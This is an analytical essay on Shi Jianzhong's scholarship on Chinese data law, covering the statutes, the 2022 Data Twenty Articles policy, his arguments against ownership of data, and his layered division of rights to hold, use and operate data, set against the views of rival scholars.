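# Shi Jianzhong on data as a legal object and on building China's data law

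## Shi Jianzhong and China's rules on data

Shi Jianzhong (时建中) is a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing. His main field is competition law, which covers monopolies, cartels and mergers. In recent years he has also written on data law, particularly on who may hold, use and sell the records that companies, governments and individuals produce. He makes most of his argument in two articles. In the first, published in the Peking University Law Journal in 2023, he analyzes the concept of data. In the second, *数据分层确权的法理构造* (roughly, "The legal construction of layered rights in data"), published in Global Law Review in 2025, he proposes a way to divide rights between the people the data is about and the firms that process it.

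Both articles respond to a gap in Chinese law. Several statutes protect data against theft, leaks and misuse, and Party policy has treated data as an economic resource since 2019, but no statute settles who may earn money from data.

### A competition lawyer turns to data

Shi earned his master's degree and doctorate at CUPL and has been a professor there since 2003, according to the university's staff profile, *SHI Jianzhong* (2024). His early books covered convertible corporate debt and company law. In 2008, the year China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect, he published a commentary on it, followed a year later by a volume on the competition laws of 31 countries. He then turned to technology companies, writing on the Qualcomm antitrust case in 2015 and editing a book on antitrust in the internet industry in 2018. In 2020 he published a paper on collusion by pricing algorithms without any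 agreement between their owners.

He has also advised on legislation. The CUPL profile lists him as deputy head of the expert group on drafting a telecommunications law, legal adviser to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and member of a State Council expert group on amending and reviewing the Anti-Monopoly Law. Only one of his listed research projects plainly concerns data law, a 2020 project on the collection and cross-border transfer of personal information during the Beijing Winter Olympics.

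The same profile, dated December 2024, describes him as vice president of the university, a post he had held since 2015. In July 2026 the Party newspaper People's Daily, in *从三个“第一”复盘携程垄断案始末* (2026), identified him as head of CUPL's data law institute and deputy head of the expert advisory group to the State Council's commission on monopoly and unfair competition. The Beijing News, in *反垄断亮剑！携程被罚没51亿余元，首破“全网最低价”潜规则* (2026), called him a CUPL professor and gave the same advisory post. Neither article mentions the vice presidency, so it is safer to describe him now as a professor, institute head and antitrust adviser.

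Both newspapers were reporting on the penalty that China's market regulator imposed that month on Trip.com, the country's largest online travel platform. The regulator confiscated 1.658 billion yuan of unlawful gains and fined the company a further 3.521 billion yuan, equal to 7.5% of its domestic sales in 2025. Trip.com had tracked hotels' prices on rival sites and used software to push its own listings below them. Shi told People's Daily that the company had combined technology, a business ecosystem and market conduct into a compound form of monopoly. In August he said that fines on platforms could exceed 7.5% in future and that he expected closer scrutiny of algorithms and backend systems, according to MLex's *China platform antitrust fines may top 7.5% benchmark, adviser says* (2026).

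That background shows in his writing on data. Throughout the 2025 article, Shi worries that large firms accumulate data and block access to it, so that smaller companies cannot get the data they need to develop new products. He opens with the problem that too little data is exchanged in the market. A privacy lawyer would probably have started with the person the data describes, whom Shi also includes in his scheme.

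### Statutes that guard against harm

The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, sets out China's general law of property, contract and personal rights. Article 127, a single sentence, provides that where other laws protect data and online virtual property, those laws apply. The article is in a chapter on civil rights, which suggests that legislators thought data deserved some protection under private law. But it does not say who holds a right in data, what powers the holder has or what remedies are available. By contrast, Article 123, in the same chapter, lists the objects of intellectual property, from literary works to new plant varieties, and gives rights holders exclusive rights over them.

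The main law is the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It covers data processing, which it defines broadly to include collection, storage, use, transmission, provision to others and publication. Its central feature is a ranking of data by the damage a leak or misuse could do. The top rank is "core data", which bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests, and which the state controls most strictly. Firms that process "important data", one rank down, must appoint someone responsible for its security and assess the risks regularly. Article 35 lets the police and state security organs obtain data for investigations after a strict approval procedure, and obliges organisations and individuals to cooperate.

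The law also has an economic side. Article 7 commits the state to protecting the data-related rights and interests of individuals and organisations, but does not list them. Article 33 requires intermediaries in data trading to ask sellers where the data came from, check the identity of both parties and keep records. Legislators clearly expected people to buy and sell data, but the law does not specify what rights in the data a seller can transfer, or what rights the buyer then holds that third parties must respect.

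The Personal Information Protection Law followed in November 2021. It applies to information about identified or identifiable people and requires anyone who processes it to have a legal ground. Consent is the best-known ground, and others include performing a contract, meeting a statutory duty and responding to a public health emergency. Individuals may ask to see, copy or correct their information and, in some circumstances, to have the processor delete it. Regulators can fine a company up to 5% of its annual turnover for a serious breach. The law does not cover anonymised information, so customers lose their claims under it once a firm has truly anonymised their records, though the firm does not gain title to those records.

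Shi sums up both laws as "defensive" protection. He reads the personal information statute as securing a right of personality (a right that protects dignity and privacy rather than wealth). It lets people resist misuse of their information but gives them little control over its commercial value and hardly any share of the proceeds. He thinks this leads to "rational apathy", in which people hand over as little data as possible because giving a company more data, or more precise data, gains them nothing and loses them some privacy. His account of what the statute offers individuals seems right, but he cites no survey or experiment to show that they respond this way, and people trade personal data for free services every day.

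The Anti-Unfair Competition Law also protects companies from each other. It already covered trade secrets, and legislators revised it in June 2025 to deal explicitly with data theft, according to China Justice Observer's *China Revises Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). The new version took effect on 15 October, after Shi's article had gone to print. It bars a business from using fraud, coercion or the circumvention of technical safeguards to get data that a competitor lawfully holds. This helps a platform whose rival has scraped its pages, but it works by condemning the rival's conduct. It is of little use to a company that wants to license its data, pledge it for a loan or contribute it to a joint venture, because that company needs to know what it has before anyone does anything wrong.

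### Data becomes a factor of production

Party policy had addressed the economic role of data before the two data statutes passed. In October 2019 the nineteenth Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses, held its fourth plenary session. The session's decision listed data as a factor of production (an input to economic output), alongside labour, capital, land, knowledge, technology and management. Shi quotes the passage and concludes from it that China now regards data as a resource.

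The 2019 sentence is about income. It calls for a mechanism in which the market evaluates what each factor contributes and pays accordingly, but it does not identify who should be paid for data. For the older factors the recipient is roughly clear, since wages go to the worker and interest goes to the lender. With data there are several candidates. A record of a taxi ride describes a passenger and a driver, is stored on a platform's servers, and may owe most of its value to an analyst who combined it with a million others.

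Song and Zhao (2024) divide Chinese research on digital law into three phases in their review, *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*. The first phase dealt with courtroom technology and the second with privacy, platforms and personal information. They date the third from the 2019 plenum.

### The Data Twenty Articles

The fullest official answer so far came three years later. On 19 December 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly published a set of policy opinions that Chinese writers call the Data Twenty Articles, after the number of its provisions. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, told the Xinhua reporter Pan Jie (2022) that the commission led the drafting, assembled experts from several disciplines and sent them to do research around the country. Xi Jinping then chaired the meeting of the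 Party's reform commission that approved the text. The official said data needed new institutions because it is intangible, use does not consume it, and anyone can copy it without limit at almost no cost. Existing rules on property and distribution developed around things without these features.

The two bodies that issued the document are the most powerful in the Chinese system, and ministries and local governments treat such documents as instructions. But the national legislature did not enact it, and a court cannot enforce it as it would a statute. Much of its language is about exploring and promoting arrangements, which is how Chinese policy usually allows for local experiments before legislation.

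The policy sets up four systems, which China Daily's *Moves on data set to drive digital fields* (2022) lists as property rights, circulation and trading, revenue distribution, and security governance. Trading is meant to take place both on licensed data exchanges and outside them. On revenue, the policy repeats the 2019 formula about market evaluation and adds that those who invest and contribute should benefit. Government, companies and society should share the work of supervising security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published an English translation as *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council on Constructing*. In its summary, the Center also highlights a call to break up data monopolies and a warning that China will reciprocate if other countries restrict data exports to it.

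The property part matters most for Shi. It gives nobody ownership of data. In its place the policy proposes three separate rights (三权分置), which in their first version were:

- the right to hold data resources, which means keeping them under one's control (数据资源持有权);
- the right to process and use data, for instance by analysing it (数据加工使用权);
- the right to operate data products (数据产品经营权), where "operate" means, roughly, to supply them to others commercially.

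Suppose a city bus company keeps a record of every fare card tap. It could hold those records even if it lacked the skill to use them. A software firm might obtain the right to process them, build a forecast of crowding from the results, and sell the forecast to shops planning their opening hours. The design is attractive because the asset can pass through these three kinds of control without anyone having to decide who owns it. But the policy's wording attaches each right to a different object (resources, data and products) without defining how the three relate, a problem that Shi stresses.

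The policy also sorts data into three classes by source. Public data is what Party and government bodies, enterprises and public institutions generate while performing legal duties or providing public services. The policy calls for wider use of this data, preferably through models and verification services that let outsiders work with it without transferring the raw records. Enterprise data is what businesses collect and process in their operations. If it involves neither personal information nor the public interest, the policy recognises businesses' interest in holding, using and profiting from it. Companies may collect, hold and use personal data only within the scope the individual has authorised, and they may not obtain that authorisation through blanket consent forms.

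The enterprise class is the only one of the three for which the policy comes close to specifying who profits, and its exception is wide because most commercially interesting business data includes information about customers. The bus company's records fit all three descriptions, because a company made them while providing a public service and they trace passengers' movements. Later policy has mostly dealt with one class at a time. In September 2024 the general offices of the Party and the State Council issued opinions on the use of public data (2024), which keep the 2022 definition and aimed to have preliminary rules in place by 2025. Shi observes that provinces still open their data to different degrees, because no national statute gives them a detailed standard for classifying it.

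### From policy to law

Shi describes the difficulties a data buyer faces because China has a policy on data rights but no statute. The buyer must check that the seller collected the data lawfully, that every later processing step complied with the rules, and that no third party has a claim. The law does not define a standard set of rights, so the two sides must write their own, with clauses on permitted uses, revenue shares and liability. Many cities run pilot registries for data property, but registrars examine only the form of an application, and the certificate counts only as preliminary evidence. A firm that expects these difficulties may prefer to keep its data to itself.

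Shi writes that transaction costs grow exponentially but gives no measurements to support this. He also doesn't show how much of the reluctance to trade comes from unclear rights and how much from other causes, such as the difficulty of pricing data or the fear of helping a competitor. Some of the scholars he cites think that China already protects data well enough and that new rights would add nothing. Disputes over data are increasing, however, with civil cases up by about 26% in 2025, according to Li (2026), in *China reaffirms push for data-rights framework amid rising disputes*. In March 2026 the Supreme People's Court was still preparing guidelines on how to protect data rights.

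Judges who write such guidelines, or legislators who one day write a statute, have to turn the policy's "right to hold data resources" into a rule that lets a court determine who acquires the right and by what act, which data it covers, whom it binds, and when it gives way to national security or the privacy of the people in the records. Shi tries to supply that rule in his two articles. He begins with the word "data", which the statutes and the policy all rely on.

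## What data is in law, and why Shi rejects ownership of it

Shi's 2023 article, *数据概念的解构与数据法律制度的构建* (roughly, "Taking apart the concept of data and building a legal system for it"), starts from the claim that lawmakers must understand what data is before they can regulate it well. In the abstract, Shi argues that changes in what carries information, and in how people transmit it, are landmarks of social progress. Digital technology made data a factor of production as well as a carrier of information, a dual nature that Shi calls unprecedented. As a resource, data also has features that land and machines lack, so in Shi's view lawmakers cannot simply copy the way they allocate rights in traditional property. They need national legislation that separates interests in what data records from interests in what people do with it, and that protects the legitimate holders of both. The 2025 article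 repeats most of this argument in more detail.

### Information, data and the digital

Shi writes in 2025 that when two devices exchange a message, information is what they transmit, data is what carries it, and the digital is the form the transmission takes. If a pharmacy chain's till records that a customer bought insulin on Tuesday, the fact that she bought it is information, the row in the chain's database is data, and the encoding that lets the till send the row to head office is the digital part. All three travel together, but Shi thinks each needs its own rules. A customer who wants to keep her illness private cares about the information, which a handwritten note could also expose, while a competitor who copies the whole database wants the data.

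Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, so the statute also treats data as a carrier of information. But the definition includes paper records, while Shi is concerned with electronic records throughout. Old paper prescriptions, for example, are data under the statute but fit poorly with his account of data as a resource.

Shi also separates data rights from digital rights. He regards digital rights as the form human rights take in a digital age, whereas data rights allocate control and benefit once data becomes a resource. He gives no examples, but a pensioner who cannot use a public service because it exists only as an app would presumably have a complaint about digital rights. A dispute over who may license a pharmacy's sales records would concern data rights. Privacy does not fit neatly into either category, because most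 lawyers would call it a human right, yet it is also one of the main interests that Shi wants data rights to protect.

Not everyone in the Chinese debate accepts the distinction between information and data. Zhou Hanhua (2023), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, uses the two words interchangeably in *数据确权的误区* ("Misconceptions about granting rights in data"), which attacks the whole idea of granting such rights. Ji Hailong (2018), in *数据的私法定位与保护* ("The place and protection of data in private law"), separates the file from its content as strictly as Shi does but concludes that the file should have an owner. People can mark off a file, control it and move it from one storage device to another, and Ji thinks the rules on possession, bankruptcy and the enforcement of debts require someone to hold title to it. Separating data from information therefore doesn't rule out ownership.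 Shi's argument against ownership relies on the features of data as a resource.

### Two kinds of interest

Shi finds four such features, and the pharmacy's sales records have all of them. The records are non-rivalrous because a drug maker can use them to plan production and a health authority can use them to track flu without either leaving less for the other. They are replicable because anyone with access can copy them in seconds. They are non-excludable, by which Shi means that several parties can control and process the same data at once without interfering with each other. They are also inseparable from digital technology, because nobody could usefully match a million paper receipts against weather records.

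Economists normally call a good "non-excludable" if its supplier cannot keep people from using it, as with street lighting. Data is often excludable, as Shi says when he discusses the features that make it a possible object of rights. A company can lock its data away and create artificial scarcity, and control over the servers works much like physical possession. He needs this point too, because a right to hold data would mean little if nobody could control it.

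Shi derives two kinds of interest from the two natures of data. A content interest is an interest in the information that data records, such as the customer's privacy, the chain's trade secrets or the state's concern with national security. A processing interest belongs to whoever collects, stores, works on or supplies the data. In the 2025 article he follows the American jurist Roscoe Pound, who held that law does not create interests but recognizes those for which people seek protection. Shi argues that processing interests deserve recognition because data gains value as people handle it and somebody pays at each step. Collection turns scattered facts into a digital record, storage puts records into a usable structure, and analysis makes them an input to production. The costs include encryption, backup systems, computing power, compliance staff and even deletion.

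In one passage, Shi writes that content interests cover both information and the resource, but then describes only the information side. So it isn't clear whether the insulin buyer has an economic interest in the record of her purchase or only an interest in keeping it from misuse. Much of the argument about who should share in the revenue from data depends on which it is.

His appeal to labour and investment is also open to challenge. Ding Xiaodong (2023), a law professor at Renmin University, argues in *数据公平利用的法理反思与制度重构* ("Rethinking the fair use of data") that the labour theory of property works for resources that only one person can hold, but that giving the first collector of data an exclusive claim would deny later collectors their chance. Intellectual property law also requires more than effort. Ding cites the US Supreme Court's *Feist* decision, which refused copyright in a telephone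 directory that took great effort to compile but lacked originality. Shi wants only limited rights for processors, so these objections don't defeat his position, but they do mean that processors' costs cannot settle how strong those rights should be.

### What counts as processing

If processors earn their interests by processing, the law has to say what processing is. Shi compares the texts and finds that they disagree.

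| Text | Acts it names |
|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 3 | collection, storage, use, refining, transmission, provision, publication |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 4 | the same seven, plus deletion |
| Cybersecurity Law, definition of network data | "processing" as one item beside collection, storage, transmission and generation |
| Shenzhen data regulations | "opening" in place of publication |
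| Suzhou data regulations | deletion and also destruction |
| Shanghai data regulations | pooling, integration, sharing, opening, operation |

(The Cybersecurity Law's definition was in Article 76 when Shi wrote, before the amendments that took effect in January 2026.) The Data Twenty Articles add more terms, including gathering, custody, trading, application and supply. Shi asks whether "gathering" (采集) has different legal consequences from the "collection" (收集) in the two statutes, and how "trading" differs from "circulation". These distinctions matter in his theory because different acts produce different interests, so a company has to know which act it has performed to know which interests it has acquired.

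Shi also draws on the 2023 article when he complains that local rules use "public data" in several senses. He blames loose concepts for inconsistent institutions. This has some merit, but the lists of processing activities are weaker evidence for it than he suggests. The Data Security Law's list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", as do Shenzhen's and Suzhou's, so a judge could treat destruction as processing without an amendment. The Shanghai article that Shi cites describes the work of the city's public data platforms and doesn't define processing.

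### Three reasons against ownership

Under Article 240 of the Civil Code, an owner may possess, use, profit from and dispose of a thing. Shi gives three reasons why this model doesn't suit data.

He says ownership is useful where things are scarce and one person's use interferes with another's. A field can't grow wheat and be a car park at the same time, but the pharmacy's records can serve both the drug maker and the health authority, so a right to exclude one of them wastes value. One objection is that a non-rivalrous input can still yield rival results. If two investment funds buy the same sales figures, the one that trades first may take most of the profit. *数据权利初始配置的法理基础与制度构建* (2024, roughly "The basis for the initial allocation of data rights") makes the same general point and concludes that the law should grant ownership of raw data to its producer and of derived data to whoever processed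 it, and give the people or firms the data came from a claim to part of the revenue. Patent and copyright law also grant exclusive rights in things that many people can use at once. Non-rivalry means that exclusion wastes some value, but one still has to compare that loss with the investment exclusion would bring in.

Shi's next reason, which seems more serious, is that ownership needs a stable object. People copy, merge and alter data, and after a few transfers it is hard to trace a title back to its source. Ji would answer that each file is a distinct object. That works for deciding who gets the files on a bankrupt company's server, but it is less useful to a company that finds its figures, reordered and with some columns missing, in a competitor's product.

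Shi also argues that one holder must have all four of an owner's powers. With data, several parties can control and process the same records, and each can create something of independent value, so no single person holds all four powers. Chinese law allows co-ownership, but co-owners share one thing and have to settle how to manage it, whereas the drug maker and the health authority may not even know of each other.

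Shi also rejects ownership because he worries about large firms hoarding data. He writes that ownership would encourage them to "accumulate data widely and build high walls", a play on a counsellor's advice to the founder of the Ming dynasty to store grain and build walls.

### Can the state own data?

Local governments have been less cautious. Shi names five provincial-level governments with explicit rules on who owns government data: Guizhou, Chongqing, Shanxi, Fujian and Guangxi. Guangxi's 2019 trial rules gave ownership of the region's government data to the regional government, and a second set gave it to the regional Party committee and government a year later. Fujian's 2016 rules, which Ding quotes, named the state as owner and placed the data under state asset management.

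So within a few years local rule-makers had named three different owners for much the same kind of record. Shi objects that only a basic law can settle who owns data, and that state ownership is a constitutional question. He doesn't develop the constitutional point, but the Constitution lists what the state owns, including mineral deposits, waters and urban land, and data isn't on the list. The Data Twenty Articles call for unified authorisation and management of public data without defining "management". Shi says that in practice departments turn the power to manage data into exclusive control, and even ownership.

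Cheng (2025), in *The Constitutional Dimension of Data Ownership*, also treats the question as a constitutional one, arguing that different branches of law bring conflicting values to it. Bao Xiaoli (2025) tries to give "management" a distinct meaning in *公共数据权属配置的再结构化* ("Restructuring the allocation of rights in public data"). For data from public administration, Bao gives the state a right to manage the data, the collecting agency a right to hold it and a limited right to use it, and an operating body the right to supply it to others. A ministry could then supervise records without claiming to own them.

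### The case for granting no new rights

Shi agrees with many of his opponents that nobody should have full ownership of data, but they disagree about whether the law should create lesser rights in it.

Zhou's argument relies on a distinction that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must first get the holder's consent at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it and pay an objectively fixed sum afterwards. Property rules suit cases where the parties can bargain, which requires clear boundaries. Zhou contrasts data with Chinese farmland, where plots have edges, leases have terms, and the state has registered households' plots since 2011. Data flows through many hands in real time, and a self-driving car that generates between one and five terabytes an hour still needs other people's data to drive safely.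 Zhou concludes that only liability rules are workable for data because it involves so many parties and its boundaries are so vague.

Zhou then argues that China already protects data more strongly than a liability rule would. Between 2016 and mid-2021, courts in Zhejiang province issued 708 criminal judgments involving data interests, and they found unfair competition in nine of the ten civil data cases they decided by judgment. But 464 of the criminal judgments were for infringing citizens' personal information. Those judgments are evidence of strong protection for the people in the records, but much weaker evidence of protection for the companies that hold them. Zhou's two claims are also in tension. If criminal and administrative law already protect data at least as strongly as a property rule would, liability rules are evidently not the only kind that can work.

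Zhou's other objection, which is harder for Shi to answer, is that dividing up rights in company data would create an "anticommons", Michael Heller's term for a resource that lies idle because too many people can veto its use. Almost every proposal for such rights divides them among the user, the collector and the processor. The European Commission considered a right for data producers in 2017 but dropped the idea after opposition from industry and others. Its 2022 proposal for a Data Act put duties on data holders instead.

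Ding prefers to regulate what people do with data, with different rules for merchants' data, personal data and data on public web pages. Most of the value comes from aggregation, so there is little point in giving each person ownership of their data so that they can sell it. By one estimate Ding cites, basic facts such as someone's age, sex and location fetch $0.0005. Companies mostly trade data through contracts that resemble service agreements, in which one side uses its data to do something for the other. Ding thinks such deals don't require anyone to be granted rights first.

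Xiong Bingwan and He Juan (2023) reply to this camp in *数据确权* ("Granting rights in data"). They argue that rules of conduct already assume that somebody has a protected position, and that granting rights need not mean granting ownership. One of Zhou's own examples supports them. When a Zhejiang court stopped a company from exploiting Taobao's data product, it said that the developer had lawful interests in the product, so the ruling relied partly on what was in effect a right.

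### Shi's replies

The most familiar argument for property is the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share an open pasture add animals until the grass is gone. Ding answers that public use leaves data intact and often makes it more valuable. Zhou says the argument's premise fails anyway, because identifiable parties have an interest in the data. Shi, who cites another article by Ding from the same year, concedes that data isn't used up. But data also carries information, and illegal collection, misuse and illegal sale can damage the interests in it. If ten brokers copy the pharmacy's database, the file is unharmed, but the insulin buyer has less privacy. Shi replies to Zhou that interested parties cannot defend themselves effectively unless the law gives them rights.

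This is a good answer for content interests, but it does little for processing interests, which are the ones that would need new law. The customer already has claims under the Personal Information Protection Law, and criminal law also protects her. If these protections are too weak, lawmakers could strengthen them without giving the pharmacy chain any new right to its database.

Shi bases the chain's side of the argument on a diagnosis of the market. China's data supply, he writes, has "three lows and one high": companies turn little of their data into assets, governments open little of theirs, individuals supply little that is useful, and a great deal of data goes unused. In his view, unclear rights make each sale costly and discourage firms from investing in the quality of their data. Trade is small and happens mostly outside the exchanges, partly because the security and privacy statutes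 make the parties afraid to deal. As a result, developers use computing power to clean bad data, or adopt federated learning (training a model across several parties' data without pooling it) to avoid disputes over rights.

The only market study Shi cites for these claims, a 2024 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, supports only the statement that supply and demand on the exchanges fall short. His opponents explain the same facts differently. Zhou thinks the exchanges do badly because they cut data off from the business that gives it value, and points out that Microsoft closed two data marketplaces in 2017. According to Ding, companies that don't share data usually hold back because it won't fit the other side's systems or because opening an interface costs too much. The preference for trading outside the exchanges, which Shi treats as a symptom, could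 also mean that private contracts work reasonably well. *On the Benefits, Costs, and De-propertizing Rule Construction of Data Property Rights* (2024) finds that such rights hardly reduce transaction costs, and that companies have several other motives to invest in data.

A better argument for Shi's side than the one he makes is that a contract binds only the people who sign it. Xiong and He propose that the law standardise data rights to different degrees, depending on how well the parties know each other, and they expect this to save substantial transaction costs. Two long-standing partners can write whatever terms they like, but a bank that lends against a database, or a buyer three transfers later, cannot renegotiate with everyone earlier in the chain and would gain most from a right with known contents. This claim is narrower than Shi's, and researchers could test it, for instance by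 comparing loans secured on data in cities with and without a registry.

Shi calls his position a middle way, in which data rights exist but carry a weaker power to exclude others. This is meant to avoid the anticommons by limiting holders' ability to block other users. But a right that excludes nobody may give a company little beyond the protection against theft and scraping that it already has under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The value of Shi's middle way therefore depends on how much exclusion he allows, to whom, and over which data. Chinese lawmakers have not settled the matter. Zhang Anyi (2026), who argues for a separate civil right in company data in *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计* ("The case for an independent enterprise data right"), writes that scholars and courts still disagree about its nature.

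## How Shi would divide the rights to hold, use and operate data

Shi accepts the main choice in the Data Twenty Articles, which was to divide up the rights in data without giving anyone ownership of it. But he objects to how the drafters divided those rights, and he spends most of his 2025 article trying to divide them differently.

### What is wrong with the policy's categories

The policy divides data into personal, enterprise and public data. Shi points out that each category has its own test. Whether data is personal depends on whom it is about, and whether it is public depends on who produced it and what they were doing. For enterprise data, he relies on a later official glossary, which covers whatever data a company produces in its operations or lawfully obtains and holds, so the test is what the company did. One record can pass all three tests, as the bus company's fare records do,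 and then its category doesn't determine which rules apply.

Wang Liming (2023), a civil lawyer at Renmin University, makes a similar complaint in *数据何以确权* (roughly, "How to grant rights in data"). He thinks "personal" describes the content of data, while "public" and "enterprise" concern who should hold the property rights in it. But Zhang Xinbao (2023), also at Renmin, builds a scheme on the three categories in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* ("Allocating data rights under divided property"). Where personal and enterprise data overlap, he leaves the rights of personality with the individual and gives the property rights to the company that did the work. So the categories can overlap and still be usable, provided there is a rule for the overlap.

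Shi also criticizes the policy for pairing each of the three rights with its own object (resources, data or products). He asks whether a company may hold a product or use a resource. If the right to operate covers only products, he sees no legal basis for selling plain data. He also asks whether a government office should have a right to operate data products.

Shen Weixing (2025), a law professor at Tsinghua University, offers a historical explanation in *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系* ("Rights and duties between data sources and data processors"). Scholars in 2022 thought of data as moving through stages, from resource to collection to product, with a right for each stage. Policymakers were also cautious at first about trade in data resources. The boundaries between the stages later blurred, and official policy came to support that trade.

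### The official definitions of 2025

In March 2025 the National Data Administration, the agency that China set up in 2023 to coordinate data policy, published new definitions in a glossary. It defined data property as a property right in particular data, which includes:

- the right to hold (持有权), meaning to keep lawfully obtained data oneself or have someone else keep it, safe from theft, alteration, leaks and destruction;
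- the right to use (使用权), meaning to process, combine or analyse data to improve one's business or create derived data, generally without giving the data to outsiders;
- the right to operate (经营权), meaning to provide data to others, free or for payment, by transfer, licence, investment or security.

All three rights now apply to "data", which removes the odd pairings. The definitions also deal with Wang's objection that "process and use" wrongly implied that data needs processing before anyone can use it. Wang had also wanted a full right of disposal, including the right to destroy data, which the glossary doesn't mention.

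Shi agrees that the glossary settled what kind of rights these are and what they apply to, but he sees four remaining problems. The glossary doesn't identify who gets each right, "data" is too broad an object, different types of data need different rules, and the division of benefits favours processors at the expense of the people and firms the data is about.

### The four layers

Shi's answer is to divide data rights by subject, object, content and strength.

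The *subjects* are the content subject, whom the data is about, and the processing subject, who controls or processes it. They correspond to the content and processing interests in his 2023 theory. A content subject can be an individual, a company or the public, with a body to manage the public's interest. A company can be both kinds of subject at once, as it is with its own accounts. Shi applies the distinction inconsistently in one place, where he bases a company's position as a content subject partly on the value its labour adds. Elsewhere he treats that value as the source of processing interests.

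He sorts the *objects* twice. One sorting goes by whether data is about individuals, companies or the public interest. Regulators can then grade it by how badly a leak or misuse would hurt national security, the public, organisations or individuals. The other sorting goes by processing state:

- raw data, as first produced or collected;
- structured data, stored in records of uniform form that fit a relational database;
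- derived data, whose content, form or structure someone has substantially changed, markedly raising its value;
- data in transit between systems or parties;
- open data, which anyone may obtain, use and share.

The *content* of the rights is the official set of three: holding, using and operating data. A processor can acquire each of them by consent or contract, by legal provision, or by labour. For example, a passenger may agree to let a company keep her trip records, the police may obtain them under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, and an analyst may turn them into a dataset with a value of its own. Shi presumably means labour on data that the analyst already has lawfully, since otherwise people could gain rights to stolen data by processing it.

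Shi bases the strength of the processor's rights on the data's processing state, then limits those rights according to the interests of the content subjects.

### A trip record as an illustration

The following example is an illustration and not Shi's own. A ride-hailing company logs a trip with the passenger, driver, route, time and fare. It stores the trip in a table with millions of others and uses the table to forecast demand by district and hour. The city then publishes hourly trip counts for anyone to download. Under Shi's rules the rights would look roughly like this:

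| Stage | Hold | Use | Operate | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip record (raw) | The company, but not exclusively | The company, within its authorisation or original purpose | Limited circulation after masking | Selling identifiable trips; stopping others from lawfully using the same source |
| Trip table (structured) | The company, exclusively | As for the raw record | As for the raw record | Stopping passengers or drivers from authorising others to use the raw data |
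| Demand forecast (derived) | The company, with power to exclude others | Free after masking | Free after masking | Tracing the forecast back to raw trips; breaching mandatory rules |
| City dataset (open) | Anyone who meets the conditions for holders | Anyone, for the permitted purposes | Same wording as for use | Use outside the permitted purposes |

If the company sends its table to an analyst, the table keeps its own rules in transit, and the transfer agreement may add more.

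The company gains most by turning the table into a forecast. It can hardly sell the table, but it can sell the forecast to any shop that wants to plan its opening hours, and a buyer who learns that the station is busy at six learns nothing about a particular passenger. This part of the scheme seems sensible.

Other parts need work. As written, Shi's ban on trading raw personal data has no exception for consent. Yet a company in China may pass such data to a third party if the person agrees again, as Zhang Suhua (2025) explains in *数据产权登记制度的体系化构建* ("A systematic design for registering data property"). Shi defines open data as free to everyone but then requires holders to qualify. His rule on operating open data repeats his rule on using it, so a start-up can't tell whether it may sell a cleaned-up copy of the city's figures. For public data, Bao at least offers the principle that the more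 public the data, the narrower the right to operate it.

### Do the five states work?

Shi criticises the policy for mixing criteria, but his own five states of data also mix them. "Raw" and "derived" describe how much work someone has done on the data, "structured" describes its format, "in transit" describes where it is, and "open" describes who may have it. A trip table that the city releases through an online interface is structured, in transit and open at once.

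This overlap is harmless for data in transit, because Shi applies the rules for the underlying type. The overlap between raw and structured data matters more. A ride-hailing app can write each trip straight into a database, which makes the record both raw and structured from the start. The company would hold it without exclusivity as raw data but exclusively as structured data, so it could gain a much stronger right merely through its choice of software. Shen sees this difficulty and thinks the source should keep its rights where data arrives more or less structured, because the processor has contributed little. He borrows the European Union's idea of "readily available data", which a holder can supply without disproportionate effort. Shi could fix much of the problem with separate scales for the amount of processing and for access.

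It is also unclear how much processing makes data "derived". Shi takes his definition from the official glossary, and neither gives a measure of "substantial" change or "marked" value. Counting trips by district takes a line of code but produces something shops might pay for, while correcting faulty GPS readings can take months and leave the same kind of data. Huang, Fan and Song, of Zhejiang University, describe a somewhat more concrete test that Zhejiang province uses for registering processed data as intellectual property. An algorithm must have cleaned, anonymised or otherwise transformed the data, mere aggregation is not enough, and the applicant must show intellectual effort. Even under that test the trip counts could go either way. (Whether a trained AI model is derived data is a harder version of the same question.)

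Companies have good reason to label their data "derived", since free sale depends on it. But derived data can be more sensitive than its source. A prediction that a named passenger will visit a cancer clinic every Thursday is more sensitive than any single record of her trips. Shi's masking condition should cover this case, but then the masking protects her, and the distinction between raw and derived data adds little protection. A raw rain gauge reading falls in his most restricted tier even though it contains nothing to mask.

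Another question is who decides when a record concerns several parties. Shi concedes that personal, company and public data will overlap in practice, but thinks the interests remain separable and that existing statutes can protect each one. He ranks a company's property interest below national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. This ranking settles most conflicts between the company and the passenger, but it doesn't help if the driver wants to take his full trip history to another platform and the history contains passengers' home addresses.

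### Wang's and Shen's alternatives

Wang proposes a "dual structure" of data sources and data processors. Sources keep their existing rights under other laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and trade secrets, and these rights take priority. Processors get a property right to hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data, and can go to court to stop interference. Fair use and competition law limit this right, and in some monopoly cases the processor might have to do business with others.

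Wang would give ordinary users no property right. He argues that their information arises automatically in daily life, that they put no extra labour into it, and that nobody could calculate one user's share in a collection drawn from millions of people. The passenger could ask to see, correct or delete her trip records, but she couldn't claim part of the income. Small merchants on a platform would mostly depend on their contracts, which he would read as allowing them to look up, copy and correct their data. A large merchant with its own data system would count as a processor too.

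Shen thinks this gives sources too little. He gives them rights close to ownership in raw data that they actively helped to create, including reviews they write and the searches and locations they leave behind. The company has parallel rights in those traces. Neither side can exclude the other, but each can act against outsiders. Since the data sits on the company's servers, the source may also demand a copy or have one sent elsewhere. These rights do not extend to derived data, so the passenger has no claim on income from the forecast. A pedestrian whom the car's camera happens to film gets no property rights in the data, because he is merely observed.

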